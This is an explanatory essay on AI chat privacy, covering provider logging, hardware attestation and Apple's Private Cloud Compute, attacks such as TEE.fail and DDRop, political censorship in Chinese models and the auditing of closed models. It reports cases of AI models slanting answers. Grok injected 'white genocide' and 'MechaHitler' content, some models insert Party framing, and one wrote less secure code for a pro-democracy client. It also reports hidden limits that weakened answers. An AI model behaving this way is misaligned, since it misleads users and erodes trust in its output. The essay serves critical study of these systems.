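A company can record conversations without meaning to. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, which describes a service designed to prevent this, gives several examples. An update may add a logging feature that happens to capture private text. The equipment that distributes traffic among servers may save thousands of requests while engineers look for a fault. Administrators generally have emergency access to the machines, so criminals try to steal their credentials.

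Most providers also keep conversations on purpose, if only so that users can return to them, and other people may read them. In August 2026 OpenAI asked a judge to dismiss a privacy suit, arguing that the user had accepted terms under which her prompts "may be disclosed to third parties", according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026). The following month, two other ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action alleging that "strangers" at outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*.

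Some business customers negotiate *zero data retention*, a promise that the provider will keep no logs. They can't check whether the provider complies, and providers don't always offer this option. InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* notes that customers who use Claude Fable 5 through Amazon's Bedrock service must accept 30 days of retention.

A court can override a provider's promise to delete user data. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 for training ChatGPT on its articles, and it wanted users' conversations as evidence that ChatGPT reproduces those articles. In May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI's policy was to erase a chat within 30 days after the user deleted it. The order required OpenAI to keep those chats until further notice, though most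 came from people with no connection to the case. The duty to save new chats ended that September. The order didn't affect customers with zero data retention, because OpenAI had no records of their chats to preserve.

The rest of the case suggests that it is hard to establish what a company has stored, even with a court's help. *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT* (Сизов, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs first asked for 120 million conversations and later accepted 20 million. OpenAI supplied the sample in December 2025, reportedly with so much removed that the court called it unusable. In July 2026, the Times and other news organisations accused OpenAI of deleting logs and concealing its search tools, and asked the court to sanction the company, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*.

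The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI deleted billions of ChatGPT's replies after they sued, in breach of an order to preserve them. They also say that one of its engineers testified about a database of some 78 million anonymised conversations, which OpenAI had built before the suit. These are one side's claims, and *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the publishers were still waiting for a ruling on the main dispute in November. If the claims are true, OpenAI kept records that its opponents didn't know about and deleted others that it was required to keep.

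Governments can demand chat records too. Gladstein (2026), in *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, writes that big AI companies comply with government requests to stay in business in some countries, and that their transparency reports give the details. Such reports typically count the demands a company received and how often it handed over data. They can show trends, but the company compiles them itself, and the law may forbid it to mention some demands. They also leave out anything a spy or rogue employee took without permission.

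### Running a model offline

The simplest protection is to keep the conversation away from any company. Alex Gladstein, who helps activists use AI through the Human Rights Foundation, imagines a dissident in Iran, India or Thailand planning a protest. If she asks ChatGPT or Claude for help, her government might later obtain her questions from the company, whereas no company has them if she downloads an open-weight model and runs it on her laptop. Gladstein adds that the commercial services generally require a credit card from a trusted bank, which rules out billions of people.

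This is also the only protection that users can test themselves. If the model still answers after they disconnect the laptop from the internet, it doesn't depend on anyone's server. The software around it could still save their conversations and send them once the connection returns, so a very careful user would keep that laptop offline permanently. Even then, police who seize the laptop may be able to read any chat history stored there. Governments can also download open models and use them for surveillance.

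The main drawback of local AI is that it is less capable. Gladstein concedes that it is at an early stage and that models small enough for a phone can't run the personal agents that activists need. One reason is that phones have limited memory. Even at 4 bits per weight, a model with 70 billion weights is far too big for a phone, although one with 8 billion takes up about 4 gigabytes and fits on a good phone.

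Running an agent's model at home hides only the work the model itself does, and agents are useful largely for what they do on other people's systems. If the dissident's agent looks up a street map of the protest route, the map company receives the search. If it emails the plan to her friends, the email provider may be able to read it.

Gladstein calls open weights "the only way" for dissidents to use AI without leaking information. That is right about ordinary cloud services, but some companies now offer remote services in which they say even they can't see users' data.

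### Evidence from the hardware

These services rely on *trusted execution environments*, protected areas of a chip meant to keep even the machine's owner from reading or altering what runs there. The chip encrypts the protected program's memory with a key that stays inside the chip. Schneier explains that this separates the company that runs the chip, such as Microsoft, from the company that secures it, such as Intel.

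Users also need to know which program is inside. In *remote attestation*, the hardware provides a signed statement identifying the program. *They don't care about this* (Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method. When the protected program starts, the chip computes a *measurement*, a hash of the program's initial code and data. On request, the chip's firmware signs the measurement with a key specific to that hardware. The user's device checks the signature, often through a service that the chipmaker runs, and compares the measurement with the one it expects. If the operator has added a line that saves conversations, the measurements won't match.

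Attestation therefore links the code people have examined to the code that is running, which publishing the server code alone does not do. It doesn't show that the code is harmless, since an operator could truthfully attest to a program that records everything. Somebody still has to examine the program, and the program must not be able to load new code after the chip has measured it.

### How Private Cloud Compute works

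Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 to handle AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone or a Mac. The original version runs on servers with Apple's own chips in Apple's data centres. Apple describes a process that amounts to the following:

1. Apple writes server software with no general logging system and no way for staff to log in remotely, even in an emergency. Only predefined types of log entry and performance data can leave the server.
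2. Apple adds the measurements of each release to a public transparency log, and publishes the program files as well.
3. When a server starts, a security processor lets it run only code that Apple has signed for it, and prevents anyone from adding more code later. The server can then attest to the software it is running.
4. The user's phone receives a list of a few available servers. It checks that each has a valid certificate and that its measurement appears in the log, then encrypts the request so that only those servers can read it.
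5. The encrypted request passes through a relay run by another company, which hides the phone's internet address from Apple.
6. One of the servers decrypts the request, runs the model, returns the reply and deletes the data. If any data ends up in the server's storage, the next restart makes it unreadable, because the server discards the storage key.

The fourth step makes this much stronger than a privacy policy. If Apple's staff installed an unlisted version that recorded conversations, phones would not send it anything until Apple listed that version publicly.

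A *transparency log* is a public record where the operator can add entries but nobody can remove one unnoticed. Most such logs use a tree of hashes. The operator hashes every entry, then hashes the results in pairs, repeating the pairing until only one hash, called the root, remains. Changing any old entry would change the root. To prove that an entry is in a log of a million, the operator supplies only about 20 hashes, since 2<sup>20</sup> is just over a million, and the user's device recomputes the root from the entry and those hashes. A similar short proof shows that today's log still contains all of yesterday's entries.

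A dishonest operator could try to show one person a special log with an extra entry for a version that spies. Outsiders can catch this only if someone compares the roots that different people have received.

Apple promises to publish a release's files within 90 days of listing it in the log, or when a relevant update becomes available, whichever comes first. A phone may therefore send a conversation to software that nobody outside Apple has yet examined. Until the files are published, the log works as a deterrent, because if Apple recorded its users, it would later have to publish the program that did so or visibly break its promise.

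Apple also uses a method called *target diffusion* to defend against an attacker who tampers with one server and tries to steer a particular person's requests to it. The system that assigns servers doesn't receive the person's name, account or internet address. The phone presents a single-use credential to show that it is entitled to the service. Apple signs the credential without seeing it, which is called a *blind signature*, so it can later recognise its own signature but can't tell whose phone the credential came from.

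Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker controls one server in 1,000, and that each request is readable by ten servers chosen without regard to the user. The attacker could read at most about 1% of requests and couldn't choose whose they were. To follow one dissident, the attacker would have to compromise much of the system, and someone would be more likely to notice that. An attacker who read one of her requests could still identify her if she mentioned her name or street.

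### Do outsiders need the source code?

Apple publishes the files of every production program, but it releases source code for only some of the parts most important for security. For most of the system, researchers therefore have to study machine instructions instead of the code that Apple's programmers wrote. Apple also gives them tools that simulate one of the servers on a Mac.

Wilde and colleagues set a stricter standard, which requires that outsiders can match the published source to the running service's measurement through a reproducible build. They examined 115 deployments of trusted execution environments, and 105 (91%) failed. For 88 of the failures, the developers hadn't published both the source code and a reference measurement or program to compare it with. The researchers reproduced seven of the other 27 deployments from public instructions and three more with private help from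 the developers. Only one of the 12 developers they interviewed called reproducibility a priority.

Apple's service would fail this test because most of its source is secret. But the test is stricter than necessary for learning whether a server records its users. Apple's measurements cover the finished program files, so researchers who study those files are studying what the servers run. They don't have to trust a compiler, because a backdoor inserted by the compiler, of the kind Ken Thompson described, would be in the files too. By contrast, if a project publishes source that nobody can rebuild into the running program, readers can't connect that source to the attestation.

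To verify the service, outsiders therefore need a readable copy of every program that can access the conversation, plus a measurement that ties those copies to the server, but they don't need the full source code. Source code still makes the job much easier, since machine instructions lack the programmers' comments and most of their names for variables and functions. AI tools that recover source code from finished programs are narrowing this difference.

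So Apple's service is fairly verifiable but not very open. Outsiders can check a good deal of what it does with users' data, but they can't take the software and start a competing service.

### Running it on Google's machines

In June 2026 Apple announced that it was extending Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud because its most demanding new models run on Nvidia chips there. Apple developed those models with Google's Gemini technology. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes a system that combines Nvidia's protected computing, Intel processors with a trusted execution environment called TDX, and Google's Titan security chip. Some of Apple's users now depend on machines that Apple did not design and does not own.

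Apple added several protections to compensate. It keeps its own append-only ledger of all Google hardware in the service, so that nobody can add a machine unnoticed. Attestation of any part that could leak user data must rely on security hardware from at least two independent vendors, so a forged Intel signature alone should not be enough to pass. Apple also extends its transparency rules to the firmware and operating system underneath the protected area, instead of relying on the chip to keep them out. A separate protected machine, which has no direct contact with outside data, holds the encryption keys.

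Apple still decides which software its phones will accept. It has promised to publish all the program files and give researchers access to live servers, but it planned to introduce the protections gradually over a summer preview, so the first users lacked some of them.

InfoQ quotes Jonathan Sandhu, a systems architect, asking what happens if a government makes a demand of Google that Apple would have fought in court. If the design works, Google has no readable conversations to hand over, but a government might demand access to its machines.

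### Google's and WhatsApp's versions

Google launched a similar service, Private AI Compute, in November 2025. Yagnik (2025) writes in *Private AI Compute* that attestation and encryption connect the user's phone to a sealed environment on Google's own AI chips, and that nobody else can reach the data, "not even Google". The announcement refers readers to a technical brief and doesn't mention a public log or program files that outsiders could inspect. Without something like these, attestation would let a phone confirm that the server is running the program Google intended, but the public would have to trust Google about what the program does. Google also presents the service as "one integrated Google tech stack", so rival vendors provide less of a check than in Apple's arrangement on Google Cloud.

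WhatsApp's Private Processing lets people use AI features such as message summaries. Meta, which owns WhatsApp, says the system does not let it read the messages. The plan Meta announced in 2025 was closer to Apple's design. It included a record of program hashes kept by another company and access to the programs for researchers.

In July 2026 a team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden reported a weakness in how such services link attestation to the conversation that follows. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) lists Private Processing among the affected systems. A phone can verify a genuine server but then encrypt its data for a malicious one, because the protocol establishes which software is running but not where the server is. The team tested seven ways of binding the attestation to the connection, and none stopped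 the attack. Publishing the genuine server's program does not protect a user whose messages have gone to a different machine.

### TEE.fail and its successors

All these designs assume that the hardware's signature can be trusted. In October 2025 researchers disclosed TEE.fail, an attack that undermines this assumption for recent server chips from Intel and AMD. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) showed in *TEE.fail* that someone with physical access to a server could carry out the attack with less than $1,000 of equipment, much of it second-hand. Earlier work had put the cost of a comparable setup at about $170,000.

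Researchers extracted the secret key behind Intel's attestations from a machine that Intel's own system rated as fully trusted and up to date. With that key, they could sign false statements about what any machine was running. They also passed Nvidia's check by presenting an attestation from a different computer, and ran a chatbot interface with no protection. A user's device would have received valid evidence that the server was sealed, while the operator could read every message.

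These chips are vulnerable because the same data in the same place in memory always produces the same encrypted result. An earlier Intel design for personal computers didn't have this flaw, but it could protect only 512 megabytes. Intel changed the encryption method to protect up to a terabyte.

In response, Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that physical attacks of this type are out of scope, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for not planning any mitigation. Intel also told Chuang and colleagues that it can't repair the encryption in existing processors with an update, and *TEE Anchor* (2026) concludes that a fix requires changes to the hardware. The Hacker News (2025) reported that, when the attack became public, there was no evidence that anyone had used it outside the laboratory.

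Without a general fix, some services have started accepting attestations only from machines in known cloud data centres, or only from chips on a list, much as Apple does with its ledger. This helps against a stranger who buys a server and attacks it in a garage, but less against someone who works in the data centre.

Attacks became cheaper and more powerful in 2026. In September, *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) described a device built from $159 of parts that can also forge Intel's attestations. An attacker can install it in one brief visit and then do everything through software. According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), it was the first attack of its kind to tamper with the contents of an up-to-date Intel TDX system instead of only reading them. Intel's stronger optional setting blocks some of what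 the device can do, but not the forgery.

Attackers don't always need physical access either. XCA's *Mior* (2026) and *SKYFALL* describe attacks on AMD's protected machines by someone who controls only the server's software.

Experts disagree about what physical attacks prove. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to AMD's technology, argues that the designers were right to leave these attacks out of the threats it is meant to stop, since users always had to trust whoever hosts the machine. Schneier argues in effect that secure enclaves are supposed to guard against exactly this kind of physical access.

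The guide's position is reasonable for a hospital that rents servers from a large cloud company. The hospital mostly fears hackers and other customers, and the cloud company has little to gain by physically tampering with its own machines. The position is much less reassuring to someone who suspects the AI provider itself, if that provider also runs the data centre and so has physical access to the machines.

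### Whom the user still trusts

People who use Private Cloud Compute no longer have to trust every Apple engineer who has a password, but they still have to trust Apple, which writes the phone software that checks the log and could issue an update that skips the check. Researchers can inspect the update, but might not do so before people install it. Users also rely on the chipmakers to protect their signing keys, on the relay company not to collude with Apple, and on independent experts to examine each release.

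Users also have to trust whoever guards the data centres. In its own data centres, Apple photographs the components of each server at high resolution before sealing it, fits a switch that detects tampering, and has an outside observer monitor the checks when the server arrives. These precautions make a physical attack harder, but users can't verify them from a phone.

Outsiders can confirm that the listed software has no evident means of recording conversations, and that a phone whose own software works as claimed will send conversations only to servers running the listed software. They can't confirm that nobody has tampered with the hardware, so a practitioner quoted by InfoQ goes too far in saying that such systems make it "impossible for a human to see the data at any point". For most people's medical or financial questions, these systems are still a large improvement on an ordinary chatbot.

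Gladstein's dissident faces a more dangerous opponent, her own government. De Meulemeester and colleagues include governments that compel access to a data centre among those who could install their device. If her government can compel that access, or pressure a company that has it, she is safer with a weaker model on a laptop that never goes online.

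## Does openness expose and undo political censorship in AI models?

A dissident who runs a model on an offline laptop keeps her questions private, but the developer may have trained the model to avoid the answers she needs. AI companies can censor political subjects through the model's weights, the system prompt or the filters around the model.

AIthropology Lab's *The answers that disappear* (2026) describes what looks like filtering. In November the group asked nine models about feminism in China, and twice saw text appear on the screen and then disappear. It asked DeepSeek in Spanish whether Chinese platforms delete feminist posts. The model opened five pages, including two reports about accounts closed for "inciting gender antagonism", and began to summarise them. A model trained to avoid the subject probably wouldn't have got that far.

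People who download a model get its weights, while the company's system prompt and filters stay on its servers. If the downloaded copy avoids a subject, the censorship is in the weights. If only the website avoids it, the cause is probably the prompt or a filter, although the website could be running a different model. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) points out that outsiders can't tell these cases apart when the weights are closed.

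### What Chinese law requires

Chinese models provide the best evidence, because Chinese law requires AI companies to censor and many of them publish their weights. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect on August 15, 2023. As Pan and Xu (2026) explain in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Article 4 requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and bans content that incites subversion or separatism or harms the nation's image. Services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China before they launch publicly. In 2024, 238 services completed this process.

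The regulator also audits how models answer politically sensitive questions. After a 2025 campaign, it reported that BaiChuan had stopped using "questionable data sources" and that other companies had improved their filters. Enforcement can therefore affect both a model's weights and the software around them.

The rules may not cover a model that people download abroad. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026) notes that Article 2 exempts research and applications that don't serve the public in mainland China, and mentions no provision specifically about publishing weights. But a developer that publicly releases the same model it uses for its Chinese service also passes on any censorship it trained into the weights.

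### What the filters block

In *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026) examined five hosted services in March 2025. They asked 80 sensitive questions in English, Simplified Chinese and Traditional Chinese, five times each. They also decrypted the traffic reaching their own browser, so they could read text that the servers had sent but the screen no longer showed. When they asked Alibaba's Qwen "Who is the leader of China?", the model answered Xi Jinping, and the service then replaced the answer with a warning about inappropriate content.

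The table gives the share of questions that each service blocked at least once. It leaves out refusals that the models wrote themselves.

| Service | English | Simplified Chinese | Traditional Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | 74% | 76% | 83% |
| Kimi | 46% | 49% | 51% |
| DeepSeek | 35% | 38% | 38% |
| Qwen | 20% | 30% | 28% |
| Doubao | 4% | 6% | 8% |

Filters on questions were very consistent, and four of the services blocked the same questions every time. Filtering was much less consistent for replies because it depends on what the model writes. Of the 349 questions that had a reply blocked at least once, only 29 had replies blocked on all five attempts.

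People who run the weights on their own computers avoid these filters, but how much this changes the answers depends on the model. In an early comparison, ChinaTalk's *Censorship’s Impact on China’s Chatbots* found that models from Alibaba and Baichuan answered differently on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, than on platforms for Chinese users. DeepSeek followed the party line in both places.

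### What stays in the weights

*R1dacted* (2025) collected 10,030 prompts that tended to trigger censorship in DeepSeek's R1 model and tested them on DeepSeek-V3, an earlier general-purpose model that contributed to R1's training. V3 censored only about 13% of them. This suggests that much of R1's censorship came from later training, although the comparison exaggerates the difference because the prompts were chosen for their effect on R1.

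R1 also writes out its reasoning before it answers. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) compared this reasoning with the final answers on 99 frequently censored topics and found that sensitive terms usually appeared more often in the reasoning. Some of that gap may exist because the reasoning is longer.

People with the weights can also test what causes a refusal. A smaller version of R1 often skipped its reasoning just before refusing, so the skipping might have been the cause. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) reports a test of this that users of an ordinary chat website can't run. When the model was forced to skip its reasoning on 100 questions, it refused only three.

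In the broadest comparison of refusals, Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, each in 100 separate conversations. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No American model refused more than 2.8% of the time. DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate about 22% of the time, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist who had contributed to nuclear weapons technology.

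The gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller on 30 less sensitive subjects, so weaker technology can't fully explain the gap on sensitive ones. Pan and Xu stress that they haven't proved that regulation caused the rest. They also reached the models through programming interfaces, so some of the refusals could have come from filters rather than the models themselves.

In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked models for help with peaceful political activity, changing only the place names and the word for the government so that the same request concerned Beijing, Washington or an invented town. Chinese models refused substantially more often when the activity was in China. They also refused requests to organise people more often than requests to express an opinion, even when the event supported the government. Earlier research found the same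 pattern on Chinese social media, where censors left up a lot of criticism but removed posts that could bring crowds together.

The difference between places also appeared in open-weight models, so at least some of it probably comes from the weights. The team's overall comparison between countries was less convincing. Chinese models seemed to refuse political requests in particular, by a margin of 18.4 percentage points, but that margin could easily have been due to chance and vanished when the team left out two American models.

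### From refusing to endorsing

Counting refusals now misses much of the problem. Ozerov (2026), in *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, asked models from several countries hundreds of questions. DeepSeek's latest model often refused to answer. Other recent Chinese models rarely refused and often endorsed the government's position instead. GLM-5.3 Flash, however, began its answer with "Yes" when asked whether China violates human rights.

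On a benchmark of 967 sensitive topics from the German company Aleph Alpha, models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI gave balanced answers only 17% to 41% of the time, according to Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026). CEIAS, a Central European institute that studies Asia, found that Moonshot's Kimi switched to Communist Party messaging in about a third of its answers on politically sensitive topics outside China, and DeepSeek in about a quarter.

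The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, found in 2025 that DeepSeek's models gave four times as many inaccurate and misleading answers to politically sensitive questions as American models, according to Axios's *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). For DeepSeek V3.1, TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* gives rates of 5% in English and 12% in Chinese.

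CAISI later tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, the model agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese and 7% in English. These scores aren't comparable with the DeepSeek figures, because CAISI had expanded its questions. In 2026 it also evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. The US government isn't a neutral judge of Chinese products, but anyone who doubts its findings can run the same weights and ask similar questions.

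Kimi's downloadable model responded very differently depending on the language of the question, whereas the filters on Kimi's website had blocked nearly the same share of questions in every language. *Controlling information in the age of AI* also reports that asking in English, French or Japanese didn't get around censorship on three Chinese chatbots. English speakers may therefore gain more than Chinese speakers by downloading a model, though the studies tested different versions. On questions about Taiwan's sovereignty, however, *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that Chinese models did worse in English.

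### Retraining the model

Perplexity released R1 1776, its retrained version of DeepSeek's R1, in February 2025. According to *R1 1776*, a page in the AI tool directory There's AI For That, Perplexity identified about 300 topics that the Communist Party censors, gathered about 40,000 user prompts in several languages, and trained the model on direct answers to them, with reasoning included.

Perplexity tested R1 1776 on more than 1,000 questions in several languages. Human annotators and other AI models judged how likely it was to evade a question or sanitise its answer. Perplexity's *R1 1776* describes the result as "unbiased, accurate, and factual", with its reasoning ability intact. But Perplexity chose the topics, the training answers and the test, so censorship of a topic it overlooked could have remained after training and gone undetected. A direct answer can also be wrong or slanted.

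A newer attempt has the same weakness. In October 2026 the company Interpretic AI altered Qwen3.8-27B and tested it in Chinese on Pan and Xu's questions. On the 113 most sensitive questions, censored answers fell from 98 to 4. Another AI model graded the answers, and Interpretic doesn't identify that model or say whether people checked its grades. The company describes its method only as a "targeted weight edit". It also cautions that a substantive answer isn't necessarily correct.

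Political bias can also affect work that has nothing to do with politics. Hirundo, a company that repairs open models, asked a Qwen coding model to write the same web service for different clients. Nearly half of the programs for a Hong Kong pro-democracy group let any logged-in user read everyone's private data, compared with about a third for a neutral client. Hirundo can't tell whether anyone intended this, and it tested only one task, chosen because the gap was clearest there. After Hirundo retrained the model, that gap was no longer statistically significant, and the share of answers it judged censored or biased fell from 46.6% to 4.0% on its own test. A significant security gap remained in one of its other comparisons. As of November 1, *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* had found no independent replication of either company's results.

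Independent testers have found that some censorship survives retraining. Ozerov measured less pro-China bias in some retrained versions of Qwen, but the original bias could still "creep out". Lingua Sinica mentions a DeepSeek model, retrained outside China, that still gave problematic answers on obvious red lines. A model that scores well on one set of questions may still censor its answers to others.

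Many organisations can afford to retrain R1. The standard way of retraining all 671 billion of its weights needs about 16 bytes of memory per weight, or nearly 11 terabytes in total. That would take about 135 chips with 80 gigabytes each. If Perplexity's 40,000 examples averaged 2,000 tokens, the amount of computation would be fairly small, because R1 uses only about 37 billion of its weights for each token. Renting the chips for two days at $2 an hour each would cost about $13,000. Preparing 40,000 good answers would probably cost far more.

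So a company or university could afford to do this, and everyone else could download the result. But R1 1776 is as large as R1 and needs about 671 gigabytes even at 8 bits per weight, so most people would have to use it through a company's servers and trust that company instead. A model the size of Interpretic's needs only about 14 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight and can run on a good laptop.

The same method can also add censorship. A government could replace the 40,000 direct answers with evasive ones, train a fairly open model on them, and supply the result to schools under a new name. A model's name is not a reliable guide to how censored it is. In Pan and Xu's tests, Llama2-uncensored had the highest refusal rate of all the American models.

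### Published prompts and rules in the United States

American models have political leanings too. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2026) asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures, then rated how favourable the descriptions were. The American models differed significantly from one another on progressive values. Some may also have picked up Chinese propaganda without their developers intending it. *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reported that GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers more favourable to Beijing when the questions were in Chinese. One possible cause is Chinese state media in their training data, which outsiders can't search.

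American companies have mostly responded to suspicions of bias by publishing their models' system prompts rather than their weights. In May 2025 xAI's Grok started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt and began publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub, where anyone can see when the published text changes. Outsiders can also test the effect of a suspicious line by sending the model the published prompt through its API with and without that line.

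Readers of a published prompt can't confirm that the website uses only that text. When Grok called itself "MechaHitler" in July 2025, readers could find the recently added instruction about "politically incorrect" claims and see xAI remove it. But xAI itself blamed a software update that had fed Grok some outdated instructions for 16 hours. A published prompt can also help rule out a cause. That month, users noticed Grok 4 looking up Elon Musk's opinions before answering contentious questions, although its prompt didn't tell it to.

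In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, a document it uses in training to describe how Claude should behave and why. By default, Claude should give balanced information on political questions and generally keep its opinions on divisive issues to itself. Outsiders can test this with matched requests, for example by asking for an equally persuasive essay on each side of the abortion debate. If one essay is much weaker, the model has fallen short of Anthropic's stated aim. Without the published rule, outsiders couldn't tell whether the company had wanted that result.

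The constitution doesn't show what else Anthropic trained into the model or what the surrounding software does. It tells Claude not to give a watered-down answer while pretending otherwise. Five months later, Anthropic released Fable 5 with hidden limits that made some of its answers less effective. Readers could spot the conflict only because Anthropic had disclosed both policies.

In July 2025 President Trump ordered US federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers must not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Suppliers can meet the order's transparency requirement by disclosing system prompts, specifications or test results, and officials should avoid demanding model weights where practicable. An agency can check these documents against the model's answers,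 but the public may never see them. The order also describes diversity, equity and inclusion as a destructive ideology, so the government is judging neutrality on a question where it has already taken a side. Still, these rules apply only to what agencies buy, whereas China's apply to every AI service open to the public there.

### Most people keep the defaults

Defenders of open models can point out that Chinese censorship is now among the best-documented biases in AI. Openness is partly responsible, but Buyl and Ozerov also measured bias in closed models, using only the models' answers. Published weights also let researchers separate the model from its filters, repeat a test on exactly the same version years later, and try to fix any bias they find.

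Few users do any of this. Qwen has been downloaded more than 3 billion times, and its users include Airbnb and Uber, according to CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find*. Developers have built more than 300,000 models on Qwen, according to *Alibaba’s open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state-run Global Times. It's unclear how many of these developers looked for political bias, let alone removed it.

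Commentators disagree about whether censorship puts customers off. IANS's *Chinese AI models lack credible data due to censorship* (2026) reports an argument that many governments and users distrust Chinese models because of it. ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* (2026) takes the opposite view, and the download figures support it. A business that wants a model to handle refunds has little reason to pay for retraining so that the model will answer questions about Tiananmen Square.

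The defaults can still matter to that business. Ozerov found that when doing routine work, some models, including OpenAI's latest image model, inserted official Chinese terms implying that Taiwan belongs to China. But telling Chinese models that they were working for a company in the United States generally reduced their pro-China bias, and that takes only one line in a system prompt.

Someone has to notice the bias before they can add that line or look for a retrained version. Pan and Xu observe that people who test a chatbot with sensitive questions often know the answers already, so they lose little when it refuses. People who ask because they don't know lose much more, and they may not realise anything is missing if the chatbot gives a confident false answer.

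## What can independent auditors establish when a model stays closed?

Perplexity could retrain DeepSeek's R1 to remove its censorship because DeepSeek had published the weights. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models secret, so outsiders can't do the same for ChatGPT or Claude. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that some safety-relevant information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive.

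An independent audit is a compromise in which the company shows a few outsiders material that it withholds from everyone else, and they tell the public what they conclude. People no longer have to take the company's word, but they do have to trust the auditors because they can't repeat the work themselves.

Without auditors, the public mostly relies on what companies choose to disclose. Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies' disclosure out of 100. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in the December 2025 edition, though new questions and newly included companies may explain part of the fall. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14.

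The index measures how much companies disclose, not whether their disclosures are true. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* shows, for example, that OpenAI names its web crawler, GPTBot, and explains how website owners can keep it away. The index awards a point for these disclosures whether or not GPTBot stays away. An auditor who could read the crawler's records could check whether it does.

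### What auditors get to see

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish several kinds of access:

- *Black-box access* is what ordinary users of a chatbot have.
- *Grey-box access* adds some internal information, such as the probability the model gave each word.
- *White-box access* is what people get when they download a model. Auditors who have it can train the model further to look for dormant abilities. They can also compute *gradients*, which measure how a small change to each part of an input would alter the output. Gradients lead auditors towards inputs that cause bad behaviour, so they don't have to guess.
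- *Outside-the-box access* covers everything around the model, such as source code, training data, documentation, deployment details and the results of internal tests. Casper and colleagues also include technical help from the developer.

Auditors can't examine the training data with the weights alone, and they may be unable to run the model if they have only documents. Casper and colleagues want serious audits to include both weights and documents. They also want auditors to state what access they had, so that readers can judge how much to trust an audit that finds no problems.

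Companies worry that auditors might leak the weights. Casper and colleagues answer that auditors can run their tests on the company's machines without being able to copy the model. Every test in their comparison that needs the weights works this way. Fear of leaks is therefore a poor reason to refuse white-box access when companies can control that access.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access should be the minimum for any audit, because it provides concrete evidence of how the specific system behaves in practice. This is an advantage over documents, which may describe a policy that nobody followed. But the results reflect ordinary use only if the auditor reaches the same system as everyone else, and a company may be able to recognise an auditor's account and give it a different system.

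### Testing three claims

A company might claim that its service keeps no logs, that its model has no secret loyalty, or that all its users get the same model. The table shows what each kind of access contributes to checking such claims.

| Access | No logs | No secret loyalty | Same model for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Nothing | May expose crude cases | May expose a difference but can't rule one out |
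| White-box | Nothing | More ways to search, still unreliable | A reference copy to compare with the service's replies |
| Outside-the-box | Server code, storage settings, engineers' accounts | Training data and records of who changed it | Routing rules and deployment records |

The software around a model saves conversations, so an auditor cannot learn from the weights what is logged. An auditor with access to the servers can read the code that runs on them and ask engineers which systems receive users' messages. The auditor can also send messages containing unique phrases and search the servers for those phrases later. If the company secretly saved a random 1% of conversations, sending 299 such messages, each in a separate conversation, would give a 95% chance that it had saved at least one.

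The auditor would still have to search the right database. The publishers suing OpenAI say one of its engineers testified about a large database of conversations, and private auditors can't make engineers testify. The company could also start saving conversations the day after the audit. Attested hardware can help with this second problem by letting users' devices check that the servers are still running the program the auditor examined.

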